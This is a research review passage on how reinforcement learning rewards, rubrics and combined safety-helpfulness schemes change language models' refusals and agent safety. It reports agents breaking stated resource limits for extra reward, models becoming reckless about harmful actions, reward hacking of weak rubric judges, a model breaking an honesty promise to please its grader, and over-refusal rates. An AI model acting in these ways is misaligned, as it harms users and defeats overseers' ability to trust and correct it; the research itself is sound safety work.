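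$$\frac{0.01 \times 148}{0.01 \times 148 + 0.99} \approx 0.60$$

The theory that predicts refusals will survive maths training also predicts that they would collapse here. Cho and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 or less. At such values, training would in theory end with the model fulfilling almost all harmful requests, though real training runs stop well before that point.

The theory treats each prompt separately, but updating a neural network on one prompt also changes its answers to others. To test whether training on maths and code affects answers to harmful prompts, Cho and colleagues gave models 1,418 such prompts from five collections before and after training. Averaged over models and collections, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning. It rose by 24.8 points in two models that other developers had trained with supervised fine-tuning,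 which teaches a model to copy worked solutions.

The averages conceal some differences. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the largest collection, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | 52.6 and 38.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 28.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 17.1 (maths), 14.9 (code) | – |
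| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 and 50.3 |

The large improvements come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which refused so few harmful requests before training that it had little room to get worse. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the safest starting model, became noticeably worse on one collection and hardly changed on the other four. A fairer conclusion is that maths rewards cause much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but may still cause some.

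*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened safety in two chat models, so harmless subject matter doesn't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model itself samples. If those samples are all attempts at maths problems, nothing directly rewards a harmful answer.

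### The starting model

Models that refuse equally often before training can differ in how often they refuse afterward. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on web text in the last part of pretraining and the other on safety data. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the safety version refused no more often than the web version. Both were then trained on an arithmetic puzzle with GRPO, and the safety version lost far fewer of its refusals.

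The same difference appeared with DPO, the method used in the checklist pipeline. After DPO on general preference data, the safety version refused 69.1% of the time and the web version 59.0%. A run on 60,000 preference pairs also reduced refusals more than a shorter run on about 20,000 pairs from another source. Training on ordinary preferences can therefore reduce refusals, and the size of the drop depends on the model's earlier training and probably on the length of the preference training.

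*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested released versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of training. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Five other versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates were 55.7% after training on general tasks, 35.1% on maths, 25.7% on code, 20.2% on a mixture, and 10.3% on instruction-following.

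Rubrics may have contributed to the increase after general training, since developers are most likely to use them for open-ended requests. But the five versions differed in training data as well as rewards, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. A model can also have a low unsafe rate because it answers harmful requests badly, even if it hasn't learned to refuse them.

### Search training and hidden erosion

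A model can keep refusing harmful requests in ordinary conversation and still become less safe in how it uses tools. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained three Qwen2.5 models and a small Llama model to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference and whether the output had the right format. The questions came from two standard question-answering datasets, not from collections of harmful requests.

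The trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as the original models did, with average refusal scores within one point on a 100-point scale. They often turned a harmful request into a safe search. For example, a trained Qwen model that was asked how to launder money searched for the consequences of money laundering. The trained Llama model was less consistent and still issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

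The researchers then tested what happened when a model began searching before it could refuse. The trained models' queries scored up to about 69% lower on safety than the original models' queries. In the money-laundering example, the original Qwen model made one safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three searches, each about a different step of the crime.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Queries that closely match a question tend to find its answer, so training favours queries that repeat what the user asked. When the request is harmful, repeating it produces a harmful query. Over 200 training steps, the models answered more factual questions correctly while their queries in this test became less safe. GRPO reduced query safety more than PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

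To reverse the loss, the researchers identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanied harmful queries, and added a penalty for moving towards it. Query safety returned to its original level without any harmful prompts in the training data, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall.

An exact-match reward is very different from a rubric, but a search query that repeats the request is much like an answer that meets criteria derived from it. The experiment also shows a weakness in the evidence from maths training, because Cho and colleagues looked only at text answers to harmful prompts. A similar test of the search models would have found almost nothing wrong.

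### Tasks with stated limits

In the maths experiments, a correct answer had nothing to do with safety. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which earning the most reward conflicts with safety. In one kind, an agent completes computing jobs using its own resources and a limited number of external requests. The instructions state the limit, but the software does not enforce it. The agent can always meet the basic goal within the limit, but it earns the most reward by exceeding the limit. The reward measures the work accurately, so an agent that earns more this way really does get more done.

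Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, once on the task reward alone and once with 1 subtracted from it for any violation. The table shows the results of 48 attempts under a tight limit and 48 under a looser one.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion, tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of full work done, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
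| Share of full work done, looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models met the basic goal in every attempt under the tight limit, so the fall from 72.9% to 25.0% comes entirely from violations. Someone who looked only at the work done would have seen a clear improvement. The penalty prevented most violations and had little downside when the agent had permission to use more. But when Shen added it after the model had learned to break the limit, it only partly removed this behavior.

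The penalty for a violation must be larger than the extra reward the violation can earn, much as the safety item in a weighted rubric must outweigh the user's items. The penalty must also apply to every violation. This is easier in a simulated office, where software records each action, than in a conversation that a language model has to judge.

The agent learned to make profitable violations even when only a quarter of its training tasks had a conflict. At a matched stage of training, it made them in 18.8% of attempts with this mixture, compared with 81.3% when every task had a conflict. With further training on the same mixture, the rate reached 97.9%. A modest share of harmful prompts in a rubric data set could likewise have a large effect eventually, if the model sometimes fulfils them.

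These tasks test whether a model respects its permissions, not whether it refuses harmful requests. A rubric might have helped, because the limit was in the instructions and a careful rubric generator would have listed it as a criterion, whereas a scam request contains no such rule.

### When harm is rare

Even a reward that penalises harm can train an agent to be reckless if harm is rare. *TAP* (Dong, Shi et al., 2026) studies agents that receive harmless requests but may cause damage while carrying them out, for example by deleting files the user still needs. The agent can check for a hazard first, but each check slightly reduces its reward. A hazard is present in about 12% of episodes in SafeTask, the paper's set of 1,295 tasks.

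Suppose that checking first always earns a reward of 0.75, while acting at once earns 1 when all goes well and −1 when it causes harm, which happens one time in ten. Acting at once has a mean reward of 0.8, so training that maximises the mean favours it despite the harm.

The obvious fix is a larger penalty. With a penalty of −10, acting at once has a mean reward of −0.1, and checking should win easily. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes most of the difference. Take a group of eight answers in which one acts at once and causes harm, four act at once and succeed, and three check first:

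| Group | Harmful action | Successful action | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful action, penalty −1 | −2.60 | +0.54 | +0.15 |
| One harmful action, penalty −10 | −2.64 | +0.41 | +0.34 |
| No harm: five actions, three checks | – | +0.77 | −1.29 |

Making the penalty ten times as large barely changes the advantage of the harmful action. It has no effect on groups in which nothing went wrong, and training on those groups makes the model less likely to check. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8 in a real training run, most episodes with a hazard still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked.

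GRPO made all three tested models less safe. When a hazard was present in SafeTask, Qwen3-8B caused harm 91.6% of the time before training and 99.7% afterwards. On CAPE-Bench, a second set of tasks, the rate rose from 31.2% to 86.3%. The proposed method, TAP, gives the worst answers in each group much more weight. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to zero on CAPE-Bench, but only to 66.5% on SafeTask.

All the requests were harmless, so this is not evidence about refusals either. But it matters for rubrics that reward speed or directness, because a confirmation step may lower the score on every prompt and prevent harm on only a few. A judge that reads only the finished answer may also be unable to detect that the agent took a risk.

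### One scale, two signs

The same grading scale can protect refusals or attack them, depending on how the reward uses it. When Latif and colleagues tried to make a reasoning model safer, they had a judge grade each answer to a harmful request from 1, for a refusal or no real help, to 5, for complete harmful fulfilment. If $g$ is the grade, the basic reward is

$$r = \frac{5-g}{4}$$

The scam message gets 0 and a refusal gets 1. Changing the numerator to $g-1$ would give the scam message 1 and the refusal 0. Under GRPO, every advantage would keep its size but change its sign, so training would favor the scam message over the refusal even though the judge was just as accurate.

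Their method does use the second form for harmless requests, scoring a refusal or an unusable answer 1 and a fully helpful answer 5. Each prompt's label determines which formula applies, so if a harmful prompt were mislabeled as harmless, the model would earn the highest reward for the most useful harmful answer. A rubric derived from the request carries the same risk.

This suggests that, for prompts already known to be harmful, a developer could use request-derived rubrics as lists of what to penalise. Simply reversing the scores would work poorly, though, because the rubric for a scam message might reward brevity and friendliness, and penalising those would favour long, rude refusals. Gibberish would also score at least as well as a considerate refusal. Latif and colleagues avoid the first problem because their scale measures only harmful help.

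The reward was used to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. For models that write out their reasoning, a quarter of the reward depends on the safety of that reasoning, so a refusal after harmful reasoning loses up to 0.25. The main training method, used instead of GRPO, scores 30 slightly altered copies of the model and moves the model towards the changes that scored best, while keeping it close to its original weights. This reduced the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%. GRPO, with the same reward but different data, only reduced it to 15.2%. A reward with the right sign is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Each result comes from a single training run, and the model that supplied the rewards also judged the final test.

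### Learning what the grader wants

Long training on task rewards may also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and to aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Any difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how far that version follows the grader.

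In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. Late in training, the model broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader over users or developers.

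The documents may have had side effects. Both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early version, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The researchers did not test harmful requests, but a model that had learned to follow its grader might refuse or comply according to what it believed the grader would reward. Criteria derived from the request would make this easy to predict, because they nearly always reward doing what the prompt asks.

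### The missing experiment

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows that rewarding a model directly for harmful answers can undo its refusals. It is less clear whether rubrics derived from the user's request would do the same by accident, because none of the experiments described here trained a model on such rubrics with harmful prompts left in and no safety instructions, and then measured its refusals.

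Viswanathan and colleagues removed toxic conversations before training on their checklists, and Huang and colleagues told their rubric writer to require refusal or a safe alternative for harmful requests.

*RUBAS* comes closest to the missing experiment because it keeps harmful instructions in the training data, but its rubric writer also sees each instruction's risk label. For benign instructions, the writer concentrates on helpfulness and usually turns off most of the safety criteria. A harmful instruction labelled benign would therefore get a rubric much like one derived from the request alone. Mislabelling a known share of the harmful instructions as benign and comparing the trained models' refusals would be a fairly direct way to run the experiment.

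## Training that combines helpfulness with refusal and safety rewards

Developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests usually train it on both a safety signal and a helpfulness score. Published designs differ mainly in how they combine the two. Three designs from 2023 and 2024 introduced most of the ideas that later ones use.

### Switching between two scores

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For the safety data, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, then picked the safest of several answers. During reinforcement learning, a rule decided which model scored an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

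$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } r_{\text{safe}}(x,y)<0.15\\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so writing a scam message well doesn't earn it a higher reward. On an untagged prompt, the 0.15 threshold is the only safeguard. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers. The other 45% would be scored on helpfulness if their prompts had no tag.

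An answer whose safety score falls below the threshold can still earn a higher reward than a refusal. Suppose that nobody has tagged the scam request, and the scam message gets a safety score of 0.10, which becomes its reward. A refusal is safe, so its reward is its helpfulness score, which might be only 0.05. The two models' scores are on the same scale, and the rule doesn't ensure that an answer below the threshold gets a lower reward than a safe but unhelpful one.

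Meta's researchers also tested how much safety data a model needs by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varying the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers became rarer, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. They used a separate classifier to count false refusals. Even with all the safety data, the model refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the ordinary helpfulness tests. But averaging over ordinary prompts can miss most over-refusal. The model refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and more safety data increased these refusals.

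One published example is a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the chat model wrote the email, and the final version refused and explained why. The early version had no reinforcement learning, so the example shows the effect of the whole process, not just the switch.

### Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* separates helpfulness from harmlessness when people label the data. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when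 they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model. Training then maximises reward under a limit on average cost, using the adjustable penalty described earlier. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as considerably more helpful. The researchers added new attack prompts before the second and third rounds, so the limit doesn't account for all of the improvement.

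A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the effect of the adjustable penalty. The researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with the lowest and highest weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 still produced smaller improvements than the adjustable penalty, as judged by GPT-4. Many of the test prompts came from safety categories and attacks, and none of the measures counted needless refusals, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

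Chittepu and colleagues built on this method by adding a final test on held-out prompts. If the model's answers to $m$ held-out prompts have an average cost of $\bar{C}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the test computes an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. The algorithm returns the model only if $U$ is zero or less, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Suppose that the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 5, and $\delta$ is 5%. With 100 test prompts, $U$ is about +0.33 and the model fails. With 1,000 prompts, $U$ is about −0.24 and it passes. To improve the odds of passing, training uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit. In experiments on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Chittepu and colleagues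 report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the average cost, and because a cost below zero doesn't necessarily mean an answer is harmless. In the original method, the safe and unsafe labels set zero as the border between harmless and harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, which don't change if the same number is added to every answer's cost, so their training doesn't tie zero to that border. The test can certify that the average cost is below zero, but we can infer little from that about how many answers are harmful.

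*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later variants of the method. RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, and SafeDPO solves a similar problem with supervised learning. The paper's own variant applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### Adding rules to a helpful-only reward

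OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* starts from a reward model that has learned only from helpfulness comparisons. By itself, that model does not rank a perfect refusal above an answer with disallowed content. The method adds a second term:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are a grader model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology", "complies with some part of the request" or "criticises the user". Which statements are desirable depends on whether the policy calls for a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for users at risk of self-harm, or full compliance.

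The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to invented examples. For a prompt that calls for refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. The fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better answer's total reward isn't at least one point higher. It can make the safety weights large enough to outweigh the helpfulness score, whereas a safety item in the weighted rubric for the scam message could not outweigh the user's items because its weight had a fixed maximum. Hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones.

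The table compares the method with training on helpfulness alone and with training that also used human safety judgements. All figures are percentages. The first three columns come from human evaluators, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two. The last two columns come from the automated grader.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 | Unsafe WildChat prompts: no disallowed content | Safe XSTest prompts: not refused |
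|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human safety judgements | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

The mix of prompts probably explains why helpfulness-only training has a better F1 than training with human safety judgements. The evaluators classed 283 prompts as harmless and only 70 as calling for refusal, and the published standard errors suggest that the first column averages over nearly all 353. If so, a model could give disallowed content on 30% of the harmful prompts and still score about 94%. This fits the WildChat column, where the helpfulness-only model gave disallowed content on 31% of unsafe prompts.

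Applying the F1 formula to the last two columns gives 81.7 for helpfulness-only training, 97.6 for human safety judgements and 97.7 for rule-based rewards. The gain over helpfulness-only training is therefore larger than in the headline numbers, and the advantage over human judgements depends heavily on the test prompts. Training with rule-based rewards led to somewhat more disallowed content than training with human judgements, but fewer refusals of harmless requests.

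The first version of the human-judgement model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, although safety examples made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. Annotators had included a bad refusal among the answers to only a third of the harmless prompts, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by adding a low-ranked refusal to the answers for every harmless prompt, and the table shows the repaired model. A rubric data set could have the same fault if many of its rubrics reward refusal and few penalise it.

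The smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Larger graders reduced over-refusal, while safety stayed about the same. Errors by a weak grader thus made the model too cautious, whereas small judges that used rubrics written from the prompt did much worse on safety benchmarks. In OpenAI's system, the rules already specify which prompts call for refusal, and a grader that misreads an answer can't change that.

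### Rewarding help within the safety policy

A simple choice between complying and refusing works badly for requests that have both innocent and dangerous uses. OpenAI's *safe completions*, which Yuan and colleagues developed and which were used in GPT-5, instead base the response on how much the model can safely say. For example, the corresponding policy on wrongdoing allows a broad overview of car thieves' common methods, but no answer that would make a theft materially easier. If a user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

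Training has two stages, and each safety-related prompt comes with a risk category and the written policy for that category. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives the policy with the prompt and chooses between a full answer, a limited answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A judge discards unsafe examples, and the model in training learns from the rest without seeing the policy text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with the product of the safety and helpfulness scores described earlier as the reward. The helpfulness score is high if an answer gives direct help, which is much the same as meeting criteria derived from the request, or indirect help, such as a useful alternative.

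To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse, and the other learned safe completions. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, but this comparison is less informative about the method because the two models differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

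In the controlled pair, safe completions produced safer answers to dual-use prompts. Safety was about the same for both models on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small decline with safe completions on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

Helpfulness, scored from 1 to 4, also rose, most of all on malicious prompts, where the gain in the controlled pair was more than a full point. The average includes only answers already judged safe. A bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2, and a suitable alternative can get 3, so a large gain on malicious prompts mostly means better refusals. However, two models may give safe answers to different prompts, and the one that answers the harder prompts safely could get a lower average because its average includes them.

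Helpfulness rose slightly on benign prompts. These prompts came from the safety-related sample, so they test over-refusal better than everyday requests would. Fewer bare refusals could explain the gain, but so could longer or more detailed answers, and Yuan and colleagues do not give a refusal rate for these prompts.

Unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On 620 biological-risk prompts, a separate grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model matched the refusal-trained model on safety for these prompts and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

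Human reviews supported the main findings. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table shows the share of answers they judged safe and, excluding ties, how often they found each model's answer more helpful.

| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
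| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The share of answers with the worst safety rating fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The reviewers used their own judgement, so these results do not depend on a grader that shares the training policy. A user who needs a detailed answer for a legitimate purpose may still find a safe summary useless, and the comparison would not show this if a refusal-trained model gave that user even less.

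### Rubrics with weights set by risk

Safe completions use one general helpfulness score. *RUBAS* is closer to checklist training because a model writes a separate rubric for each task. Each rubric covers up to four dimensions: safe use of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. The importance of each dimension depends on the label of the task:

| Dimension | Weight on harmful tasks | Weight on sensitive tasks | Weight on benign tasks |
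|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool inputs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Final response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Each dimension scores from −1 to +1, and the rubric reward is their weighted average. Suppose an agent writes and sends the scam message, which passes the helpfulness dimension and fails the other three. With the weights for harmful requests, it scores −1, and a refusal with the opposite marks scores +1. If someone mislabels the request as benign, the scam scores (3.0 − 1.5)/4.5, or about +0.33, and the refusal scores −0.33. The wrong label would reverse the training update even if the rubric kept all its safety dimensions.

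The training set has 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. Simple programs check nearly all the criteria, for example by looking at which tools the agent used. A judge model decides only whether a response is a refusal.

*RUBAS* compares its reward with two simpler ones under GRPO. One used the task label and a fixed rule, such as rewarding refusal without tool use on harmful tasks. The other used a safety classifier's output for the response. Each cell gives the average risk over four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, followed by accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks.

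| Model | Before training | Label rule | Safety classifier | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 / 83.7 | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.0 / 79.2 | 15.9 / 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 / 85.3 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 24.8 / 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 / 68.4 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 20.7 / 0.0 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, rubrics reduced average risk by 36.8 points and tool-use accuracy by 4.2 points. The label rule reduced risk about three-quarters as much, and on Qwen3-14B it did almost as well as the rubrics. Much of the benefit on those two models therefore seems to come from adding a safety reward, with detailed rubrics providing a further improvement that varies by model.

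Rubrics made the clearest difference on GLM-4.7-Flash, where models trained with either of the simpler rewards repeated text or failed to use tools at all. Those models still had lower average risk than the rubric-trained one, so a safety score can improve because a model has stopped working. The rubric-trained model could still use tools, but its risk fell by only 8.9 points. Its failure rate on a test of malicious instructions placed in prompts hardly changed, going from 69.5% to 69.8%.

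Experiments removed one dimension at a time from the Qwen3-8B rubrics to measure what each contributed. Without the final-response dimension, the safety score fell by 12.0 points. Without helpfulness, tool-use accuracy fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly. Helpfulness has no weight on harmful tasks, so this effect comes from only 353 sensitive and benign tasks. Removing the tool-input dimension raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, so that dimension also helps keep the agent useful.

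Over-refusal is harder to assess because none of the six reported scores measures how often an agent refuses a harmless task that looks harmful. An agent that refused everything would score badly on the tool-use benchmark, but the tasks in that benchmark are ordinary. In one published case, a user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files. Most of the other trained models deleted files at once, while the rubric-trained one asked for confirmation. Most users would probably welcome that, but they could find it tiresome to be asked when less is at stake.

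### Judged pairs and leftover caution

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for this kind of over-refusal. In its method, MOSAIC, an agent plans its next step, may write out a safety check, and then either uses a tool or calls a special refusal tool. The agent attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie. MOSAIC uses no rubric or harm labels.

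If one attempt causes harm and the other three are equally good refusals, the harmful attempt gets 0 and each refusal gets 2. If all four attempts cause harm, a veto would give them the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them, but a judge that compares pairs can still favour the least harmful one. Because the comparison is only relative, training may then reinforce an unacceptable answer.

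The researchers trained four models and tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs malicious tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. The table gives refusal rates before and after training.

| Model | Harmful tasks | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% |

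Before training, Phi-4 was by far the most cautious model on harmless tasks. Training removed more than half of its needless refusals but also made it less safe. Malicious instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 28% of the time after training, up from 19%, and those hidden in tool outputs succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%. The other three models refused more harmless tasks after training, and the largest refused 39% of them.

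Small differences in this table may be noise. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times with the same settings, and the resulting models refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks. Training with a judge that labelled each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate produced a model that refused 79%, which is within that range. That model did clearly worse on some other measures, including resistance to instructions hidden in tool outputs.

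The written safety check had a stronger effect. Without it, the trained Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks, but it also refused fewer harmless ones (7% instead of 15%). Some of the caution that remains after training may therefore come from telling the agent to think about safety, whatever reward it trains on. Similarly, adding the prompt and the refusal tool to GPT-4o, without further training, raised its refusals from 0% to 92% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 19% on harmless ones.

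### What each design must know about the prompt

The table compares the designs by the information each one requires before scoring an answer and by its measured effect on harmless or ordinary requests. The measures in the last column differ too much to rank the designs.

| Design | What the reward needs besides the prompt and answer | Effect on harmless or ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between scores | A safety tag | About 0.05% refused in ordinary tests, far more on borderline prompts |
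| Limit on average cost | No label | No count of needless refusals |
| Rule-based rewards | Whether the prompt calls for refusal or compliance | 3.0% refused, against 1.9% for helpfulness-only training |
| Safe completions | A risk category and its policy | Slightly more helpful answers to benign sensitive prompts |
| Rubrics weighted by risk | A label for harmfulness | Tool-use accuracy changed by −4.2 to +2.6 points |
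| Judged pairs | No label | Refusals changed by −24 to +10 points |

When rewards depend on how each prompt is labelled, labelling mistakes carry over into training. In OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, an automatic system labelled each training prompt with the type of response it called for, and people labelled the same prompts independently. The people agreed with 85% of the system's "comply" labels and 90% of its labels for a brief refusal. The system labelled 2,855 training prompts "comply", so at that rate people would have chosen a different response for roughly 430 of them. Many of those presumably called for a refusal, which the rules would have penalised. The trained model was still much safer than the helpfulness-only one, so training can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels, at least when many other prompts reward refusal.

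Designs without labels depend more on the judge or cost model to recognise harm in the answer. This helps when a request hides its purpose, because a dangerous answer may look dangerous even if the request doesn't. Safe completions use both kinds of information, since a category determines which policy the grader applies to the answer. This may partly explain their gains on dual-use prompts. The category only has to identify the subject, which is easier than deciding whether the user means harm.

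### How much the results depend on the judge

A model can raise its reward by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric rewards from either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. At regular intervals, three leading models checked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge all three models rejected.

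With the weak judge, the share of these false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept climbing after the reference models' scores levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with rubric rewards also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the weak condition is realistic.

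Both judges wrongly passed answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or covered a related topic instead. If a judge made the first of these errors on a refusal criterion, such as "declines and gives no usable details", it might pass an answer that apologises and then gives the details. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test refusals, so nobody knows how common this would be.

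A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. It applied the rubrics fairly well, but the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. After a model was trained with this judge on medical questions, reference models using the rubrics preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers became more complete by 1.07 points but less accurate by 0.85 and less concise by 2.91.

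Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. In a sample of nearly 13,000 rubric items, such items carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests a problem for safety. A scam message can easily meet a criterion that requires a fraud warning by adding a sentence, whereas a criterion against helping with fraud belongs to the kind that carried little weight and on which answers did not improve.

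The results on combined rewards differ in how much they rely on a judge model. Crowdworkers counted the harmful answers in *Safe RLHF*, and human reviewers checked the main claims about safe completions. The safety-data experiment in *Llama 2* is weaker evidence because the scores came from Meta's own safety and helpfulness reward models. The rewards in *RUBAS* rely little on a judge model, but programs can only check what the rubric writer thought to include. Agarwal and colleagues kept most of the gains when they replaced GPT-4o with another judge, but they found that the judge's choice between two attempts depended partly on their order.

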